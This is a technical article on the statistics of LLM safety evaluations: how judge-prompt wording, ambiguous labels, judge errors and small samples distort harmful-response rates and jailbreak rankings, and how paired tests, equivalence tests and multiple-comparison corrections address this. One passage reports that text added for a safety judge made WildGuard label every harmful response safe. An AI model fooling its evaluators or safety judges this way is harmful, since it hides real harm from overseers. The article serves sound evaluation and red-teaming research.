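|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from rewording, not from the persona or the method of assessment. For example, DeepSeek V3's rate nearly doubled between two system prompts that few readers would expect to differ so much in effect. It was 17.8% under "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and 35.1% under "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

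The rankings changed much less than the rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two wordings averaged 0.89, so two wordings disagreed on an average of less than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every wording, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it.

The order of the models in the middle was less certain. Zhang redrew the 400 prompts at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and found that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet flipped in 83.6% of these resamples. The figure is high partly because a resample counts as a flip if any two of the 12 wordings disagree, which is likely whenever two models are close. In the original data, GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine wordings, Sonnet under two, and they tied under one. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 flipped in 55.8% of resamples by the same measure, although GPT-4.1 never had the higher rate under any of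 the 12 wordings in the original data. The order of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 flipped in 51.5%, so MiniMax's first place is less certain than DeepSeek's last place.

Copyright prompts account for most of the variation between wordings. Pooled over the six models, the harmful-response rate on these prompts varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up 100 of the 400 prompts, so it alone can move the total by about 10 points, and the pooled total varied by only about 12. By the same arithmetic, the rate on the other 300 prompts varied by at most about 3.5 points. It is also debatable whether a paraphrased song lyric counts as harmful. A team that cares about weapons or cybercrime should therefore be less alarmed by the headline 24-point swing, and should report copyright separately.

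The cybercrime result is more reassuring. Its average rate was 15.0%, close to copyright's 17.5%, but it varied by only 3.5 points across wordings. The judge found no harmful responses in the harassment category under any wording, so the lack of variation there shows little.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is right, or whether any of them is. The judge, Sonnet, was also one of the six models under test. If Sonnet is lenient towards its own responses, it would rank too well under all 12 wordings, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. An appendix checks whether the excluded judgments mattered, but it reports a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5, while the main results report 18.6, so the check offers little reassurance.

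Zhang also tried three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. Each judge received different wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest judge, with an average harmful-response rate of 14.2%, but it received only the third wording of each type. Sonnet's average with those same wordings was about 17%, so the wording may well have made GLM-5 look strict.

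### Responses that are neither safe nor harmful

Weak models often produce text that neither refuses nor helps. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models with up to four billion parameters on five benchmarks. It scored harmful responses 0, safe responses 1, and ambiguous or irrelevant responses 0.5. Averaging these scores makes two incoherent answers count the same as one refusal and one harmful answer.

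An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Model X's responses are 20% harmful, 60% ambiguous and 20% safe. Model Y's are 30% harmful, 10% ambiguous and 60% safe.

| Ambiguous responses count as | X's harmful-response rate | Y's harmful-response rate | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 30% | X |
| Half harmful | 50% | 35% | Y |
| Harmful | 80% | 40% | Y |
| Nothing (left out) | 50% | 33% | Y |

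Shaik and colleagues recalculated the real rankings under six such treatments. For 16 of the models, they had labels from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. With GPT-4o as the judge, 55% of the HarmBench labels were ambiguous, and a model's rank moved across an average range of 7.44 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and plainly unsafe requests, only 6% were ambiguous and the range was 0.75 places. With Llama as the judge, the range was 4.50 places on HarmBench and 1.19 on Simple Safety Tests. The two judges gave the same label to 75% of the HarmBench responses. They differed mostly over which responses were ambiguous, and only 4% of responses were labeled harmful by one judge and safe by the other.

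Ambiguous labels were more common when a model's text was less fluent or strayed from the request, so a score that depends on them partly measures competence. Larger models' outputs receive fewer such labels, so a comparison of six leading models may hardly be affected. A comparison that mixes strong and weak models, or includes a jailbreak that garbles the output, is more likely to be affected.

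The team proposes multiplying each average score by the share of responses with a clear label. This lowers the score of an incoherent model, but it is another way of combining safety and coherence, and incoherence does not make a model dangerous. Reporting the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares side by side loses no information. If the plan needs a single number, it should specify in advance how to score ambiguous responses, and the report should also give the results with all of them counted as safe and with all of them counted as harmful.

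### How often judges are wrong

Developers usually report good accuracy for their judges, but that accuracy may not hold for the responses in a new evaluation. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human annotators gave almost exactly the same labels as before. When the responses read like stories, HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard, another safety judge, went from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard barely changed. The 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge is 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain. But a model that tends to answer in narrative form could look safer than an equally harmful model that answers in lists.

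Text aimed at the judge can do much more damage. WildGuard labelled every harmful response as safe when certain text was added, although the harmful content was still there.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger human audit of judges under attack. Its team ran five attacks on four open-weight models (models anyone can download), using 100 HarmBench prompts. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. The paper reports that they found only 1,437 of these harmful, which is 22%, though it prints 78% beside that number. The team then tested four other judges on a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average they did little better than guessing. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's.

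These error rates of around half apply only to the responses left after screening. The screening removed the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge and usually the most common, and left cases that one judge had already misjudged or that were really harmful. The same judges would be right much more often on a complete set of responses. The audit also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed as safe.

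The consequences for comparing attacks are still serious. When the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, an attack that samples a very large number of responses dropped from first place to last in one comparison. A panel of judges would not have prevented this misranking, because on some prompts nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

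Other evidence suggests that judges' errors differ between models. Beyer and colleagues had two commonly used judges label about 5.3 million responses. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models, even though all four models in that comparison were derived from Mistral 7B. They accept that imperfect judges are the only practical way to score responses on this scale, and recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defence.

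### When the judge is harder on one model

An error that affects all models equally may leave their order intact. Unequal errors can create a difference from nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues express this in one formula. If α is the true harmful-response rate, the judge will on average report

reported rate = (share of harmful responses it catches) × α + (share of safe responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

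A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still produce scores that are not comparable. In their example, both models have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm from the first model and raises more false alarms on the second.

Suppose models A and B from the earlier grid both really give harmful responses to 70 of the 350 jailbreak prompts (20%). The judge catches 63 of the 70 for each model. It wrongly flags 5% of A's 280 safe responses but 15% of B's, perhaps because B explains at length what it is refusing to do.

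| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 63 | 63 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 14 | 42 |
| Reported rate | 22% | 30% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this gap, which the judge created entirely and which more prompts would not remove.

A human-labelled subset can correct the error. The team draws 100 of each model's responses at random, and annotators label them without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. The corrected rate is the judge's flag rate on all the responses, minus the judge's flag rate in the subset, plus the annotators' flag rate in the subset. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, whatever the size of the subset. Suppose the judge flags 22 of A's 100 responses and the annotators flag 20, while the judge flags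 30 of B's and the annotators flag 20. If the judge's rates on all the responses are also 22% and 30%, the corrected rates are 22% − 2% = 20% for A and 30% − 10% = 20% for B.

The correction makes the estimate of the gap less precise. Before it, the 95% interval ran from about 1.5 to 14.5 points, which excluded the true value of zero. Afterwards it runs from about −9 to +9. Part of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 labels per model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the reported interval should reflect uncertainty from both the test responses and the labelled ones.

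The labelled subset must include responses that the judge called safe, because otherwise it will show the judge's false alarms but not the harm it missed. The subset must also cover every model. If a team labelled only A's responses and subtracted two points from both rates, it would get 20% and 28%, and the false gap would remain.

A common alternative makes this mistake worse. It estimates the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it catches) and specificity (the share of safe responses it passes), and then solves the formula above for α:

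corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A's values of 0.90 and 0.95 give a denominator of 0.85. For B, the formula with these values gives (0.30 − 0.05)/0.85, or 29.4%, so the false gap grows from 8 points to 9.4. With a poor judge whose denominator was 0.3, an 8-point gap would grow to almost 27 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this, in which a judge marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction shared between the models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49, so the whole interval was in the wrong direction. Correcting each model separately, with a refined version of the subtraction method, correctly put Gemma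 ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still missed the true value.

The judge in that case was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1 for guessing. Fiedler recommends reporting this sum minus one for every model, along with the difference between models, and weakening the claim when the sum is low or the difference is large. A shared correction can still mislead when the models are nearly tied, even if the judge's measured performance differs little between them. In a second test, on mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge seemed about as good on both, but the shared correction still led to the conclusion that one was worse.

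*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human labels also contain errors, which carry over into the corrected rates, and that treating these labels as the truth measures the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy. Two people should therefore independently label at least part of the subset, using the harm definition in the registered plan, and the report should include how often they disagreed.

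Labeling 100 responses per model for the planned comparison of model A with its five rivals under the jailbreak means reading 600 responses, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may fail on jailbroken ones, so each of the three methods in the grid needs its own labels, for a total of 1,800. A team that can't label this many responses should start with the ones behind its primary comparisons.

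## Choosing how many prompts and repeats each cell needs

A cell can be too small to support a claim even when every label is right. If a model gives 5 harmful responses to 50 prompts, its rate is 10%, but another 50 prompts of the same kind might well have given 4% or 16%. Much current practice for measuring this uncertainty follows Miller (2024), who adapted standard statistics for surveys and experiments to AI evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate in that larger set.

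### The error in a rate and in a difference

For a harmful-response rate p on n independent prompts,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a rate of 10% and 50 prompts, this is √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 8 points either way. For two models tested on separate prompts, the squared errors add up:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

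The table gives 95% margins for rates near 10%. Its last column gives the highest true rate compatible with a cell containing no harmful responses.

| Prompts per model | Margin on one rate | Margin on an unpaired difference | Upper bound after zero harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 pp | 17 pp | 11% |
| 50 | 8 pp | 12 pp | 6% |
| 100 | 6 pp | 8 pp | 3% |
| 350 | 3.1 pp | 4.4 pp | 0.9% |
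| 700 | 2.2 pp | 3.1 pp | 0.4% |

Halving a margin takes four times as many prompts. Even then, a true gap equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap too small as often as too large. Planners therefore set the power, which is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

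Distinguishing a harmful-response rate of 10% from one of 15% requires 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 prompts per model. An imperfect judge raises that number even if its error rates are the same for both models. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones. The expected flagged rates are then 13.5% and 17.75%, so the gap shrinks to 4.25 points and the team needs about 1,140 prompts per model.

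Later work has changed Miller's advice for small cells. The usual interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which holds only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* and found that with 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse near 0% and 100%. For the model that complied with one of 25 harassment requests, the usual interval runs from −4% to 12%. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

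[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For one harmful response in 25, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.7% to 19.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) favours Wilson intervals below 100 items and warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For differences between two models' pass-or-fail results on the same items, none of the bootstrap intervals tested reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

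When none of the responses are harmful, the usual formula gives a margin of zero. A better upper bound is the true rate at which this result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the true rate is p, the chance of no harmful responses to n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 11.3% for 25 prompts. (For larger samples, 3/n is close enough.) If the judge catches only 90% of harmful responses, the bound rises to 11.3/0.9, or 12.5%. A team that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs 299 prompts with no harmful responses.

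### Giving both models the same prompts

The unpaired formulas waste information when two models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, and that variation affects both models. Miller recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, which cancels out the shared variation.

Under the jailbreak, model A gave 77 harmful responses to 350 prompts and model B gave 84, counting partial answers. Suppose the responses line up like this:

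| | B harmful | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 56 | 21 |
| **A safe** | 28 | 245 |

Only the 49 prompts on which the models disagree can show which is safer. McNemar's test asks whether a 28–21 split would be surprising if each disagreement were a fair coin toss. It would not (p = 0.32). Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of the test for small samples, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. The paired standard error, where b and c are the two disagreement counts, is

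√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which gives 2.0 points here, compared with 3.2 for the unpaired formula. The 95% interval for the two-point gap narrows from between −4 and 8 to between −2 and 6. The more often the models fail on the same prompts, the greater the gain.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score, and offers this as a rule of thumb for planning. All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so a safety team should check the rule on pilot prompts before relying on it.

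### Which leaderboard gaps were large enough

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this reasoning to a public leaderboard. The required sample for a pair of models is

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the per-prompt differences) / gap²,

and the resolution ratio is q = N/N*, where N is the number of questions in the benchmark. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared on four benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics, gave 40 pairs.

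| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 pp | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 pp | 10 | 4 |
| Over 5 pp | 23 | 0 |

Correcting for 40 tests to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% requires a sample about 2.1 times as large. With this correction, the number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14, including one with a gap of more than five points.

An "unresolved" comparison can still be statistically significant, because when N* uses the observed gap, q ≥ 1 is equivalent to a p-value below about 0.005. On the benchmark HellaSwag, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 or 0.054 depending on the version of McNemar's test. The required sample for that gap was 20,255, so q was about one half. Kotawala accepts that for a single pair, q adds no information to the p-value. The formula is more useful before an evaluation, when the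 team can enter the smallest gap that matters instead of the observed gap.

Pairing reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 on these data, compared with an unpaired design. Miller's sample-size formula already assumes pairing, although Kotawala calls it unpaired and presents the reduction as an improvement on it.

### Near-duplicate prompts

All of these formulas assume independent prompts. Benchmark builders often write several versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In m versions of each request, the variance of the score grows by the design effect,

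1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation between prompts that comes from differences between requests. Suppose 50 cybercrime prompts are ten requests in five wordings each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 50 prompts are worth about 17 independent ones.

The effect can be large. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from a template-based mathematics benchmark. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was just as wide in the second case, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Looser groups have less effect. For example, the repository a coding task came from explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results.

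Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within groups from the evaluation data. On one reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and Qiu found that resampling whole templates reached only 85% coverage with ten templates, because a small number of groups reveals little about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates the within-group correlation, ρ, from pilot data or earlier models' results, then widens the interval by the square root of the design effect. This correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary scores. It failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage fell as low as 76%, so it may also fail when a safety team reports whether a persistent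 attacker eventually succeeds.

The number of prompts a comparison needs depends on whether the gap between the two models varies by group. Kotawala examined two neighbouring models that were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The required sample was 433 questions if the questions were treated as independent. Accounting for subjects raised it to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032, because the gap was concentrated in particular subjects. A safety gap that comes mostly from one harm category is similarly weak evidence about other categories.

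### More prompts or more responses to each

A team can also ask each model the same prompt several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. With K responses to each of n prompts,

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance between prompts in their true harmful-response rates and W is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. Repeats shrink only W.

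When 10% of a model's responses are harmful overall, the value of repeats depends on how the harmful responses are spread across prompts. If the model always responds harmfully to one prompt in ten and never to the rest, the within-prompt variance W is zero and repeats add no information. If every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful response, the between-prompt variance V is zero, and ten responses to each of 50 prompts estimate the rate as precisely as one response to each of 500. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts always do at least as well as repeats. Repeats are worthwhile when good prompts have run out or cost much more to write than responses cost to collect.

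The right mix of prompts and repeats also depends on the intended claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider set of similar questions. If a buyer cares only about 50 specific requests, evaluators can measure the rate on those requests as precisely as they need by adding repeats. But a claim about cybercrime requests in general would still rest on 50 prompts, however many responses they collected.

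Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and collected five responses at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label across their five responses at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the five on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough. That is true for classifying an individual prompt, but a rate over hundreds of prompts averages out many of these changes in label, and its standard error already accounts for them.

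Repeats help more in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts and leaves the randomness of the responses, which repeats reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeats. Pairing or repeats alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Refusals may behave differently from coding answers, so a team should run a pilot with about five responses per prompt and estimate V and W for the difference between its own models.

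Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise instead of running more repeats, unless the evaluators want to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and can make a prompt with a 40% chance of a harmful response look safe every time.

Part of the noise comes from the judge. Larsen found that the Claude 3.5 Haiku judge, running at its default temperature, judged identical responses differently in 0.44% of Llama pairs and 3.6% of Qwen 2.5 pairs. Judging each response several times averages out these random errors, but not a consistent bias against one model.

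### Showing that two models are about equally safe

Summaries often report a non-significant gap as "no difference". In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out that such a result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. If a non-significant gap is read as no difference, the easiest way for a developer to report that a new model is as safe as the old one would be to test it on very few prompts.

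An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models' rates is too small to matter. It doesn't try to show that the rates are identical, because no test can prove that and two different models almost never have exactly the same rate. Lakens (2017) describes a procedure in *Equivalence Tests* that uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of five points, one test must reject the possibility that model B's rate is at least five points above model A's, and the other must reject the possibility that it is at least five points below. If both p-values are under 0.05, the team can call the models equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

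In the paired example, the gap is 2.0 points and the standard error is 2.0. The test against a gap of −5 passes easily, but the test against +5 gives z = (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 and a p-value of 0.067. The 90% interval, from −1.3 to 5.3, includes both 0 and 5, so the team has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

Suppose it registers the same margin again and runs 1,000 new prompts. Model A gives 228 harmful responses and B gives 240, and they disagree on 140 prompts. The gap is 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.7 to 3.1, which is within the five-point margin, so the models are equivalent by that standard. The p-value for a difference is 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 from the smaller run. The p-values alone therefore don't show that the smaller run was inconclusive while the larger one established equivalence.

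With a margin of three points, the larger run would have failed, so the team must set the margin before it sees the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest difference that matters for lower back pain, because that is where patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal". In a safety evaluation, a margin of five points may be reasonable when both models fail on a fifth of jailbreak prompts. For requests for help with nerve agents, the same margin would allow a model that complies 5% of the time to count as equivalent to one that complies 1% of the time.

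An equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points needs about 480 prompts for 80% power if the true gap between the models is zero and they disagree on 14% of prompts.

### What 50 prompts per category can support

When a small cell reaches significance, the observed difference is usually larger than the true one. Suppose the true rates are 10% for A and 15% for B. If A gives exactly 5 harmful responses out of 50, Fisher's test is significant only when B gives at least 14, an observed gap of 18 points. A less strict test based on the normal approximation would reach significance about 12% of the time. The significant gaps would average about 16 points, more than three times the true gap, and about 3% of them would make B look safer. Selecting significant results from small cells produces gaps like the cybercrime result in the 126-cell grid, 8% against 26%.

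A team still planning that grid should sort its possible claims before collecting any responses.

| Possible claim | Decision | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One model is safer than another in one category (315 comparisons) | Drop; publish the counts as exploratory | 50 per category |
| A is safer than each of its five rivals under the jailbreak | Pool all seven categories and add prompts | 700 in total |
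| A is safer than B on cybercrime under the jailbreak | Fund only if the decision depends on it | About 350 |
| A category's rate is below 1% | Fund only for the most dangerous category | At least 299, with no harmful responses |

Testing the pooled claim requires more than the 350 prompts in the original plan. To detect a five-point gap, from 22% to 27%, with 80% power after correcting for five comparisons, Fisher's test would need about 1,700 prompts per model. McNemar's test would need about 640 if the models disagree on 14% of them. Using 700 prompts, 100 per category, leaves a little room for more disagreement. Across six models, this adds 2,100 responses under the jailbreak, as many as the team would save by dropping one of the other two methods. The added prompts must be new requests, not rewordings of the old ones.

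The figure for cybercrime assumes true rates of 10% and 15% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. The team could also combine related categories, such as cybercrime and chemical weapons, if it names the group in advance. That would cut the unpaired margin from 12 points to 8, but the result would apply only to the combined group.

NIST describes a mixed model, a compromise between pooling results and analysing each cell separately. It analyses all the results together and estimates how much questions differ in difficulty. NIST found that such models often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can extend the model to harm categories, so that it pulls extreme cell estimates towards the average and reduces exaggeration. A team that uses a mixed model should still publish the raw counts.

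## Correcting for many comparisons

A plan with only twelve comparisons has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false positive at the 5% level, if the models do not differ and the tests are independent. Correction procedures reduce this risk, but they either require larger samples or miss more real differences.

Corrections for many comparisons control one of two error rates. Let R be the number of differences that a team declares real, and V the number of those that are not real. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the evaluation, counting V/R as 0 when R is 0. The family is the set of comparisons that the error rate covers.

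Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared differences that are false, in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). When no real differences exist, this share is 1 if any difference is declared and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, the probability of declaring at least one false difference. When some differences are real, the false discovery rate is lower, so a procedure that controls only this rate can declare more differences.

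### Four procedures on twelve p-values

Suppose a team compares model A with four rivals in three harm categories. The table lists the twelve p-values in order, with each procedure's threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
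| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0081 |
| 7 | 0.024 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 | 0.0094 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | 0.0107 |
| 9 | 0.060 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 | 0.0134 |
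| 11 | 0.47 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 | 0.0148 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0161 |
| Declared real | 8 without correction | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and holds every p-value to the result, 0.0042. The third p-value, 0.0045, just misses.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here it stops at the fourth p-value, 0.009, which is above 0.05/9. The threshold can rise because once the team has declared two differences real, for example, only ten comparisons remain that could produce a first false positive. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate as Bonferroni's does and never finds fewer differences, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

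Benjamini-Hochberg starts from the largest p-value. The threshold for the p-value of rank i is i × 0.05/12. The team finds the largest p-value at or below its own threshold, which is 0.024 at rank 7, and declares significant that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value. A p-value can therefore pass even if it exceeds its own threshold. If the sixth and seventh p-values had been 0.0255 and 0.026, both would have passed, because 0.026 is below the rank 7 threshold of 0.0292.

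The rule compares the number of low p-values found with the number expected by chance. If the models were equal, an average of 0.29 of the twelve tests (12 × 0.024) would have a p-value of 0.024 or less. The team found seven, so chance accounts for about 4% of them. Including the eighth would raise this to 6% (12 × 0.041/8), which is over the limit.

Benjamini-Yekutieli follows the same steps but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12, or 3.10, so its guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other.

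### What a 5% false discovery rate promises

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a study of training methods meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to change an answer to suit the user. Of their 166 tests, 77 remained significant after the correction, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less. If the share of false positives in this study matched the 5% limit, about four of the 77 would be false positives, but the procedure does not identify which ones.

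Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% does not guarantee that at most 5% of the discoveries in any particular study are false. The rate is an average over repetitions, so a single study might contain no false discoveries or ten.

It also does not give the chance that a particular finding is false. When two models are equal, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real differences mostly produce small ones, so false discoveries tend to lie near the cutoff. In the twelve-test example, chance alone would produce an average of 0.012 p-values at or below 0.001, and the team found two. Chance would produce an average of 0.144 between 0.012 and 0.024, and the team found two there as well (0.019 and 0.024). By this rough arithmetic, about 0.6% of findings like the first pair are false, compared with about 7% of findings like the second. A summary that reports all seven as "significant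 after correction" should also list the p-values, because the label hides this difference.

### Choosing the family

Whether the team declares a difference real depends on which other comparisons it puts in the same family. Suppose the twelve p-values, grouped by harm category, are 0.0002, 0.009, 0.024 and 0.47 for cybercrime; 0.001, 0.012, 0.060 and 0.83 for harassment; and 0.0045, 0.019, 0.041 and 0.21 for misinformation. The next table shows how many of the twelve differences the team would declare real under four different choices of family.

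| Family | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve together | 3 | 7 |
| Three families of four, one per category | 6 | 7 |
| The twelve, plus twelve very large real differences | 3 | 8 |
| The twelve, plus twelve with p-values above 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Applying the Holm correction separately within each of the three categories doubles the number of differences declared significant. Each category then has its own 5% risk of a false positive, so the chance of at least one in the whole evaluation can reach 15%. Separate corrections are reasonable if three different readers each care about one category, but not if the summary will present the most striking result of the three.

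Benjamini-Hochberg is more sensitive to what else is in the family. Adding twelve comparisons with a model that everyone knows is unsafe would make the comparison with p = 0.041 a discovery, even though its own data hadn't changed. Adding twelve pointless comparisons would remove four of the seven discoveries. Mytsyk and colleagues put the whole paper in one family because they consider the false discovery rate a property of all the comparisons a paper reports. This prevents them from picking convenient families, but so many of the 166 tests had strong effects that the correction only lowered the cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.023.

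A sensible rule is to correct for every comparison that could have supplied the headline. In the 126-cell grid, the cybercrime gap between models A and B has a p-value of 0.031, which would be significant if the team had registered it as the only test. If the team would have reported a gap in any of the seven categories, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0071. If the gap could have come from any of the 315 comparisons, the threshold is 0.00016. Model A gave four harmful responses out of 50 and B gave 13, but B would have needed 21 to meet that threshold.

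Some claims need no correction. For example, "Model A is safer than every one of its five rivals" is true only if all five differences are real. A team that makes this claim only when all five tests are significant at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of making it falsely. If only three tests are significant, though, the team can't switch to "safer than three of its rivals" without a correction. The plan for the grid made a separate claim about each rival, so it needed a correction.

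### Comparisons that share prompts, a judge and models

The tests in a safety grid are not independent because the models share prompts and a judge, and each model appears in several pairs. If the models' scores are equally precise and equally correlated, model A's lead over model B has a correlation of 0.5 with its lead over model C.

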